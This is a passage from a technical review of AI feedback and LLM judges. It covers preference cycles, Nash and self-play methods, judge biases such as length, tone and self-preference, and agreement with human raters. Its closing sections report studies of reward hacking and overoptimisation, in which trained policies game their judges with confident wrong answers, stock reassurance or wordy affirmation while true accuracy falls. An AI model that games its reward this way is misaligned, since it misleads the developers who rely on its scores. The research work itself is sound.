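A model can keep this information without taking every pair as input. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a preference model that gives each reply a vector instead of a score. In two dimensions, the preference for A over B can be a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, which changes sign when A and B swap places. Three vectors of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, give 0.69 for each step of the cycle, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 2/3.

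Even with a judge that represents the cycle, the update may lose it:

- **Win rates within the group.** If a group contains A, B and C once each, every reply wins one comparison and loses one. The win rates are all 0.5, so the advantages are zero.
- **A fixed reference reply.** If the reference is A, then C earns the highest reward. If it is B, A does, and if it is C, B does.
- **A knockout.** With three replies, one sits out the first round. If the majority decides each match, that reply always wins.
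- **Online DPO.** The update pushes A above B, B above C and C above A. When the policy writes all three equally often, these pushes cancel.

The choice of a fixed opponent also matters in practice. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 language models by their win rates against a fixed opponent, using each of the 20 as the opponent in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent was used.

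### Looking for a policy that no other policy beats

Game theory offers a goal that makes sense even when there is no best reply. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the probability that a reply from policy π beats a reply from policy π′. The goal is

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The inner minimum finds the strongest opponent for each policy, and the outer maximum finds the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. An opponent can always copy π and win half the time, so the best achievable value is 0.5. A policy that reaches this value is a Nash equilibrium, or "minimax winner", and no other policy beats it more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if policies may choose among replies at random.

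In the cycle, the solution is to write A, B and C each a third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes A, this mixture wins with probability 1/2 when it writes A, 1/3 when it writes B and 2/3 when it writes C, for an average of 1/2. The same average holds against an opponent that always writes B or always writes C. A policy that always writes A loses to C with probability 2/3.

With the mixture, each of the three people gets their favourite reply a third of the time. If the policy always wrote A, one person would always get their favourite and another their least favourite. This is a reasonable case for mixing when people disagree about values or taste, but a poor one if the cycle comes from a judge's mistakes.

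### One step of Nash learning

Munos and colleagues train a pairwise judge and suggest starting from a prompted language model. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first blends the current policy π with the reference model μ, then raises the probability of replies that beat the blend:

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)
π_new(y) ∝ m(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m))

Here η is the learning rate, τ is the weight of the KL penalty, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the policy writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, the reference writes each a third of the time, η is 1 and τ is 0.1. The blend is 57.3% A and 21.3% each for B and C. Against this blend, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. The new policy is 57.3% A, 20.1% B and 22.6% C, which is closer to equal thirds than the original policy was.

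Munos and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty included. After T steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)). With τ at 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps, although the policy may converge much faster in practice. The proof also assumes exact win probabilities, which a developer training a language model has to estimate from samples.

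The researchers tested the method on summaries, with the largest PaLM 2 model as evaluator. A policy trained against a blend with a one-eighth weight on the initial policy beat the RLHF baseline 59.8% of the time. Pure self-play beat the baseline 48.9% of the time, and a policy trained only to beat the initial policy did so 14.8% of the time. The researchers caution that this isn't a fair test of Nash learning against RLHF, because the baseline used a different kind of judge. The results also contain a small cycle, though margins this small could easily be noise. Self-play beat the policy trained on an equal blend 50.1% of the time, that policy beat RLHF 50.1% of the time, and RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time.

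### One step of self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced self-play preference optimization, or SPO. They prove that one policy playing against itself is enough to find a minimax winner, because the game is symmetric: both players would start with the same policy and make the same updates. For replies to a prompt, the update is

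π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(η · E[2P(y ≻ y′) − 1]), with y′ drawn from π

From the same starting policy, and with η again at 1, the average preferences are 0 for A, −0.13 for B and 0.13 for C. The new policy is 59.8% A, 17.4% B and 22.8% C. C's share rises because it beats A, the most common reply, while B's share falls even though it beats C. If C became common, B would gain, and later A would gain again. The policy can keep cycling, so the basic guarantee applies to the average of all the policies from training. Averaging is inconvenient for language models because the developer would have to store many large policies.

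Within-group win rates estimate the same reward that SPO uses, since the other outputs in the group come from the current policy. A, B and C should therefore have equal win rates when the policy writes them equally often. If it writes A too often, groups such as A, A, B, C become common. If a tie between the two As counts as half a win, A's win rate is 1/2, B's is 1/3 and C's is 2/3, so the update favours C. Near the equilibrium, though, GRPO would enlarge small random differences.

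Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on three simulated populations, each with consistent preferences over three options. SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while training with a reward model typically ended up choosing a single option. They kept updating the reward model during training, so an outdated model is unlikely to explain the difference. When they randomly flipped some of the labels in other tasks, SPO did worse than training with a reward model in some environments, because it had no learned model to average out the noise. All the experiments used control tasks and toy problems, not language tasks.

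Later work applies the idea to language models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), a separate method despite its name, looks for the same equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues used a game-theoretic method that handles several objectives to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on rubric-based AI feedback. The models beat all the baselines on instruction following and general chat. These methods also differ from standard ones in other ways, so better results don't show that accounting for cycles was the reason. The equilibrium is also unbeatable only according to the judge. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that Nash methods optimise against a fixed preference model, which remains vulnerable to overoptimisation.

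### How often judges give cyclic verdicts

Comparing three replies in pairs gives eight possible patterns of verdicts, two of which are cycles, so a judge that guessed would produce a cycle 25% of the time. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four judges compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents, with each pair judged three times. Xu and colleagues compared replies to general instructions, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared long answers to questions and took the majority of three verdicts.

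| Material | Judge | Cycle or other transitivity violation |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, judged on coherence | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| Summaries, judged on coherence | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| Summaries, judged on coherence | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| Summaries, judged on coherence | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% |
| Replies to instructions | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Replies to instructions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
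| Long answers | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Long answers | Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% |
| Long answers | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15.3% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as untestable when the first two verdicts rule out a cycle. If they leave such triples out of the total, a judge guessing at random would score 50% on their measure, and their rates would be lower as a share of all triples. Some studies also count inconsistent ties as violations. *TrustJudge* (2025), for instance, counts a violation when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but prefers A to C.

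The average rate of cycles can be low even when some prompts have many. Each of Gupta and Kumar's documents had eight summaries, which form 56 triples, and between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle on coherence. On the worst document, 30.4% of Mistral-Small's triples were cyclic, more than guessing would produce on average.

### Human disagreement or judge error?

Several results suggest that most of these cycles are errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker of Xu and colleagues' two judges, was close to guessing, and position bias affected more than 96% of the instructions it judged. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, and violations were most common when the three models being compared were similar in quality. Zarei and colleagues kept only triples in which the judge chose the same winner in both orders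 for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of these were cyclic, and four of the eight combinations of judge and prompt had no cycles. But this filter kept only 117 to 365 of 800 triples and probably removed the closest comparisons, where real cycles would be most likely.

Gupta and Kumar tried to remove the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, but this didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human rankings. That result can't settle the question, because their human rankings came from average scores, which can't form a cycle.

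The other possible explanation is that a judge trained on text by many people has absorbed their disagreements. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's violations remained even when all three of its verdicts were the same in both orders. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks, using four wordings and both orders. They tested a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. Violations remained even when the wording and order were held fixed, and they were too large to be noise around one ranking. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did.

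But the models were also inconsistent on two tasks that had correct answers. Some of the rankings inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by size among 50 US cities, while the main ranking placed it 41st. Differences in values can't explain this, so even when several rankings fit the data well, that doesn't show that they represent different groups of people.

Chawla and colleagues also compared models with people on moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. The main pattern in people's answers, with a weight of 59%, was to spare children and pregnant women. A second, with a weight of 26%, was to spare high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 3 12B had several rankings, but its two main ones matched neither human pattern, so its inconsistency didn't reproduce the human disagreement. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, close to the main human pattern. A developer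 would get consistent labels from it, but those labels would leave out the second human pattern.

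## How closely predicted preferences match human ones, and where they differ

The case for using a model's predictions in place of people's choices rests on four claims:

1. The judge agrees with people on sampled pairs.
2. It still agrees with them on the pairs that training produces.
3. Its remaining errors are not systematic.
4. Human choices are the right target.

If all four claims are true, replacing human comparisons with predicted preferences saves money and changes little else. But a judge that agrees with people on most pairs can still train the policy in the wrong direction if its errors are systematic, and a judge that matches people perfectly will also reproduce their mistakes. Existing pairs can test three of the claims. The remaining claim, that the judge stays reliable as the policy's outputs change, can't be tested on a fixed set of pairs.

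### Agreement on sampled pairs

The natural standard for an AI judge is how often people agree with one another. On Reddit summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model that Lee and colleagues tested agreed with human raters 78% of the time, though only on pairs where the rater had been very confident, compared with 73% to 77% agreement between people.

PaLM 2 dates from 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including ten recent models. Its benchmarks include MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons judged by experts, and JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively correct labels. The table shows the share of labels that each of five judges matched.

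| Judge | Released | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The best new judge models are far better than GPT-4o at recognising correct answers, but barely better at predicting which reply an expert will prefer. Either the experts disagree with each other too much for any judge to score higher, or the judges' preferences differ from the experts' in ways that greater ability doesn't change.

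The MT-Bench percentages leave out pairs that the experts called a tie. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa adjusts observed agreement for the agreement expected by chance. On MT-Bench, it was only 0.38 to 0.51, and the researchers conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. But the two measures were probably computed on different pairs. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, which is above that range. A kappa of 0.49 makes more sense if ties are included, since it corresponds to 66% agreement with three equally common labels. If so, judges usually pick the same winner as an expert who prefers one answer, but often fail to predict when the expert will call a tie.

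Judges can also appear to beat people because researchers often compare the judge with the majority of several people, but compare people with one another individually. Suppose each person independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs, but one person agrees with the majority of three others on 74%, so a judge exactly as good as a person would seem to be 6 points better.

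An AI judge has an advantage when it is compared with the combined ratings of several people, while those people are compared only with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this by comparing each human rater with the median of the others. On three software benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies fell below this human baseline overall, and using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges brought no consistent improvement. Those judges scored single outputs, but the same problem arises when judges compare pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which argument was more persuasive 56% of the time, while the judge matched the majority 72% of the time. If the raters judged independently, one person could match the majority of the others at most about 67% of the time, which would reduce the judge's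 lead from 16 points to as little as about 5.

Agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time on whether replies broke a rule, close to the 88.9% agreement among people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Claude-4-Sonnet matched the majority of three experts on 50 of 100 samples, no better than chance.

Average accuracy can hide low accuracy on some kinds of prompt. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label replies and had people check 500 pairs from each main category. The labels were 78% accurate on open questions, 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. The judge tended to reward detailed, attractive replies whether or not they were right. Comparing each final answer with a standard answer first raised accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple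 choice. The JudgeBench results suggest that the best judges of 2026 need this help much less often, but a developer using a small, cheap judge may still need it.

A developer who tunes a judge on a few examples can overestimate its agreement even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored codebases from 1 to 5. After tuning, its score matched the reference score exactly for 80% of the 15 codebases used for tuning, but for only 51.9% of all 54, or about 41% of the other 39. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the codebases and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

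### How people rated the trained policies

A more direct test is to train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, and ask people which is better. Lee and colleagues did this for three tasks. On summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to the baseline (a fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning) 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy to the baseline 73% of the time. On helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%. When comparing the two policies directly, people preferred the AI-feedback policy 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpfulness, and neither result differed significantly from an even split.

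To measure harmlessness, people rated each reply separately as harmful or harmless. They rated 88% of the AI-feedback policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the baseline. The AI judge had matched human harmlessness labels on only about 70% of pairs. A policy can evidently do well without close agreement on individual pairs, perhaps because the human labels were noisy. The harmless rate also doesn't measure usefulness, since a policy can raise it by refusing more often.

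These are early results with small policies, and similar averages can hide different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, while the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote less fluently, but a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference between the two policies. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone.

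Li and colleagues trained a policy on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels. It won more often in human comparisons, but the share of its replies that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. Style improved, while correctness and truthfulness got worse. With the labels based on standard answers, the satisfactory share rose by 2.08 points. The test had 240 prompts, so these changes amount to about 11 fewer satisfactory replies and 5 more. Changes this small could be partly due to chance, but their direction is consistent with how accurate each set of labels was.

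### Random and systematic errors

The same accuracy can have very different effects on a policy, depending on whether the judge's errors have a pattern. *ROPO* (2024) defines random noise as a fixed probability η that a label is the opposite of the true one. If people prefer A with probability p, the noisy labels favour A with probability

p′ = (1 − η) · p + η · (1 − p)

With p at 0.8 and η at 0.2, this gives 0.64 + 0.04, or 0.68, so A is still ahead. As long as η is below 0.5, random flips never change which reply should score higher. They only make the preference harder to detect, and in this example it takes nearly four times as many labels to establish A's lead with the same confidence.

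Suppose the judge makes no random errors but adds a fixed bonus of 0.5 to the score of the longer reply. If the shorter reply is truly better by 0.3, people prefer it 57% of the time, but the judge gives it a probability of only 45%. The bonus reverses the preference in every pair where the shorter reply is better by less than 0.5, and it exaggerates the gap whenever the longer reply is better. Collecting more labels from this judge only makes the wrong answer more certain.

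A judge that favors longer replies can have the same agreement rate as one that errs at random. Suppose the longer reply is better in half of all pairs, and the true quality gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A judge that adds 0.5 to the longer reply's score then gets about 19% of pairs wrong, as does one that flips 19% of correct verdicts at random. A policy trained on the random judge's labels learns slowly but in the right direction, while one trained on the biased judge's labels learns to write longer replies.

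*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias". People have systematic biases too, so "low-bias" is too generous, but the distinction explains why a consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one.

Jahan and colleagues counted 419 cases in which GPT-4o's choice between two long answers differed from the human choice. GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of them, or 59%. The expected number would be about 210 if people had preferred the shorter and longer answers equally often and length had no effect on the errors.

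### Length

When Zarei and colleagues let models write summaries without enforcing a length, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs with a clear verdict. The winners were 13 or 14 words longer on average. With an enforced limit, the average difference shrank to about one word and the longer summary won 57% of the time. The study had no human ratings, so some of the longer summaries may have been better.

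A better test is to pad a reply without adding content, as in *Judging the Judges* (2026), where a positive score means that a judge favours the padded reply. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. When the researchers instead removed useful content from a reply, all five judges in the study preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so even the judges that favoured padding could recognise useful detail.

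Newer AI judges may be biased against padded replies. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two language models from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded replies, but all five newer models marked them down. Although the prompt said to ignore length, padding the better reply changed more than 5% of each newer model's verdicts, over and above those that changed when the same prompt was sent again.

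These results seem to conflict with those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, with a maximum of about 0.01. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which strongly favoured padding in *Judging the Judges*, had a correlation of 0.0025. This is probably because Norman and colleagues used ordinary replies, which differ in quality as well as length. A judge that wrongly rewards padding but rightly rejects rambling answers could show a correlation near zero. So a developer who wants to rule out length bias needs to use pairs that differ only in padding, and to pad the better reply as well as the worse one.

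### Tone, citations and polish

Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Tone also affected language-model judges from 2026 at least as much as those from 2024, although the newer judges had almost no position bias. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may explain only part of the drop.

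The typical decision model was 66% accurate on the original pairs. Adding an invented citation to the worse answer raised its accuracy to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The model was avoiding the citations, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean it judged the answers better. This avoidance may partly reflect good judgment, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. A test with real citations would settle whether it does.

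A bias can change a soft label without changing the verdict. In four of the tests, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same. A developer who checks only the verdicts would miss the bias, but a reward model trained on the probabilities would learn it.

An AI judge can miss serious faults in code that looks polished. In one of Wahi's examples, a backend service kept allocating memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it under sustained load. The judge praised the code's conventional style and gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. In another example, the code silently discarded every error, and the judge approvingly called this defensive.

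Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, because a majority vote cannot remove an error that most of them share. Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95 between the prompts' effects on the two groups. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also found that judges agreed with one another more than with people. Noise in the human ratings could produce some of that gap, but shared errors would also produce it.

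### A judge's own outputs

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model's own replies may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older model families compare replies from all four. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies 16 points more support than it gave the others, partly because Qwen wrote the best replies. It is fairer to compare how different judges rated the same replies. Qwen's replies got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a difference of about 8 points. Measured this way, every family favoured its own replies, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

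Familiarity may explain much of this. Judges predicted text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%. This statistical association doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

Judges can also appear to prefer their own answers when questions are difficult. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer only because it can't identify the right reply. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge often voted for that answer too. This kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments. The remaining self-preference varied by model. Gemma-2-9B still gave its own inferior replies 23 points more support on one benchmark, while several other models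 had no bias left.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* and found that the models did not generally prefer their own work, after controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was. The models rated selections of ready-made story elements, so there was no writing style to recognise. But selections that the prompt called the judge's own averaged 4.9 out of 7, and those it attributed to another model averaged 4.5, regardless of who had really made them. A prompt that asks a model to compare replies should therefore leave out who wrote them.

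In most AI feedback, both replies come from the same policy, so a fixed bonus for the author cancels out, but a preference for predictable text can still affect the comparison because one reply can be more predictable than the other. Who wrote a reply matters more when the pairs mix sources, as in Li and colleagues' training data, where some of the nine replies to each prompt came from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

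### Whether human choices are the right target

The human standard depends on which people a developer asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries under the same instructions. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers.

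One crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's ratings did. The crowd's ratings also carried no detectable information about which of 16 systems had written a summary, so a perfect imitation of this crowd would be useless for choosing the best summariser. The experts had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which may have increased their agreement. The data can't show which group was right.

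Human preferences can be inaccurate on tasks that have an outside standard. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human preferences with the true reward on two control datasets and found that they contradicted it in 60% of pairs on one and 55% on the other, so random labels would have been more accurate. People may have been judging something the reward left out, such as how natural a movement looked, but a policy trained on their choices would still do worse on the stated task.

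People share some of the biases that researchers find in AI judges, such as a preference for longer summaries. A judge that matched people perfectly would reproduce that bias, so removing it would lower the judge's measured agreement with people.

Different measures of human judgment can also give conflicting results. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the trained policy more often but found fewer of its replies satisfactory. A developer who wants correct answers should give more weight to the share of satisfactory replies. For matters of taste, choices between replies may be the better guide, provided they come from the people who will use the model. Human choices are a reasonable target for some tasks but a poor one for others, and a developer can't tell from a high agreement rate which case applies.

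### What people still do

Using AI labels moves human work to other parts of the process, such as writing the rules. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes AI feedback as based on a human-written constitution. Bai and colleagues also kept human comparisons for helpfulness.

Developers also need human labels to check their judges. Reflection AI's 2026 report on Beam, for example, describes calibrating its generative reward models against human judgments. Wahi's contract-review judges rely on records from working reviewers, who mark whether a clause breaks a rule, which words are at fault and why. These labels can be corrupted after people write them. A faulty import marked some violations as approved clauses, and an automatic optimiser then deleted correct rules from the agent's prompt to fit the wrong labels.

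Human preference data is still used for training. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) takes its human helpfulness preferences from three public collections, one of them published in 2025. For its synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model writes the replies and Qwen-3-32B labels them. Because the two datasets differ in who wrote the replies as well as who judged them, comparing them can help a developer decide how to spend money on data but can't isolate the effect of the labels.

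People have moved towards checking AI labels because human labels cost much more. In Li and colleagues' 2024 project, three people's labels for one pair cost ¥6.3, about 20 times as much as AI labels for all nine replies to a prompt. By October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues were paying between $0.31 and $7.28 per thousand verdicts from 2026 language models, and at most $0.20 per thousand from typed decision models. At these prices, a developer can label every pair with a model and spend the human budget on cases where the model's errors would do the most harm. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping carefully trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

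## How a policy comes to exploit its judge's errors

A judge's accuracy on existing outputs poorly predicts its accuracy later in training, because the policy's outputs keep changing. Training rewards any change that makes the judge overrate them.

### Judge error, reward hacking and overoptimization

A judge that accepts a wrong answer has made an error, whether or not training led the policy to produce that answer. *Reward hacking* means that training has taught the policy to produce outputs that the judge overrates. *Overoptimization* is the more specific case in which the judge's score keeps rising while quality by the true standard falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a formal definition of reward hacking that requires true performance to fall, which makes the two terms almost equivalent, but many experiments use the looser definition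 above.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on its own verdicts. The model answered school mathematics problems, judged each answer without seeing the correct one, and was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou suppressed the model's written reasoning to keep its accuracy low, and checked the answers against a key not used in training.

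Before training, the model accepted 72% of its own answers, although its accuracy was only 21%. That gap is ordinary judge error. Training raised the acceptance rate to 94% but left accuracy almost unchanged at 20%. The increase in acceptance is therefore reward hacking rather than overoptimization.

The acceptance rate depends on the policy's accuracy a, the share of correct answers the judge accepts (the true-positive rate, TPR) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate, FPR):

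acceptance rate = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

Before training, the judge accepted a share of answers equal to 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651, or 0.716. That share could rise without the judge becoming more lenient. When Zhou applied the original judge to a sample of 128 problems, its false-positive rate was 65% on wrong answers from before training and 89% on those from afterwards. So the false-positive rate depends on the policy as well as the judge. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter than the earlier ones and cleanly laid out, with faulty arithmetic.

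The formula also shows that the acceptance rate can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a, since the false-positive rate can't exceed 1. At 21% accuracy the limit is 79 percentage points, and the gap reached 73.5. When Zhou let the model reason in writing, it got 84% of a related set of problems right, which lowered the limit to 16 points, and the gap after training was about 9. A policy that is usually right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept, but the risk is larger on harder tasks, where the policy is wrong more often.

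Zhou also trained a model with the same algorithm and data but rewarded it for matching the correct answer. The gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed within a percentage point of where it started, and accuracy rose by about three points. The inflated acceptance rate was therefore caused by the judge's reward rather than by DPO alone.

### The policy has to produce the error first

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of outputs the policy has sampled. A judge's error therefore affects training only if the policy produces an output that the judge wrongly rewards. A judge might accept any answer written in Latin, but a policy that never writes Latin won't learn to exploit this.

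Once both conditions hold, the flaw can grow quickly, because each update makes it more common and gives the judge more chances to reward it. Suppose 1% of outputs have the flaw and each update raises its odds by 10%. The flaw appears in 9% of outputs after 24 updates, about half after 48, and 91% after 72. A developer who looked at a few outputs early on could easily miss it.

### The rise and fall of true quality

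In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked how the gold evaluator scored the policies' replies.

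The gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the curve well:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the benefit declines. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20) and returns to zero when d is 12.2 (a KL divergence of 148). In general, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at 2.72 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data and note that it probably fails very close to the starting point.

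Larger reward models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so policies could train against them for longer before quality fell. Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence.

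Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. With half as much variance in the noise as in quality, a 3-point rise in score brings 2 points of quality. That is less than the score suggests, but quality still goes up. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is also why a distilled reward model goes stale.

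Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a normal distribution, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. A developer should therefore let K grow only with the logarithm of M. A hundred times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 4.6, and any further increase lets the policy move without additional information to guide it.

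Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold evaluator of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels had no noise, a curve based on √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gain. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted almost equally well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. They obtained these gains by picking or reweighting replies from a fixed model, without training a policy.

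Their result adds the amount of data to the 2022 curve and explains where the peak should lie, but doesn't describe the fall beyond it. It is also optimistic for AI feedback, because the labels in their experiments came from the gold evaluator itself and so had no systematic bias.

### What exploitation looks like

In an early example, Bai and colleagues found that Constitutional AI policies trained for too long responded too harshly to harmful requests or added the same stock reassurance to most of their replies. Asked whether one race was superior to others, one policy correctly rejected the idea and then told the user at length that they were valued. A kind sentence may well make a reply less harmful in a single comparison, but a reward model that has learned this will also reward the sentence where it makes no sense. Bai and colleagues describe these behaviors from reading the outputs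 and don't say how often they occurred.

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, saw something similar in everyday conversation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next, and a judge scored each prediction on how similar it was to the real reply and how much of that reply's information it included. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the model's replies became wordy and full of needless affirmation. Human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one in 36.5% of comparisons before training, and in none after training on the judge's scores.

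The probability that the model gave to the real replies also fell sharply, especially when it reasoned before answering. This is weaker evidence than the human comparisons, because reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on a few outputs even when those outputs are good. However, only two annotators made the comparisons. The judge gave high scores to replies that people rejected, even though it could see the real reply.

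In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics with a live judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The reward for each solution was the share of eight sampled verdicts that accepted it. Accuracy on held-out problems rose to 73% and then declined while the reward kept rising. A policy rewarded for correct answers instead reached 77%.

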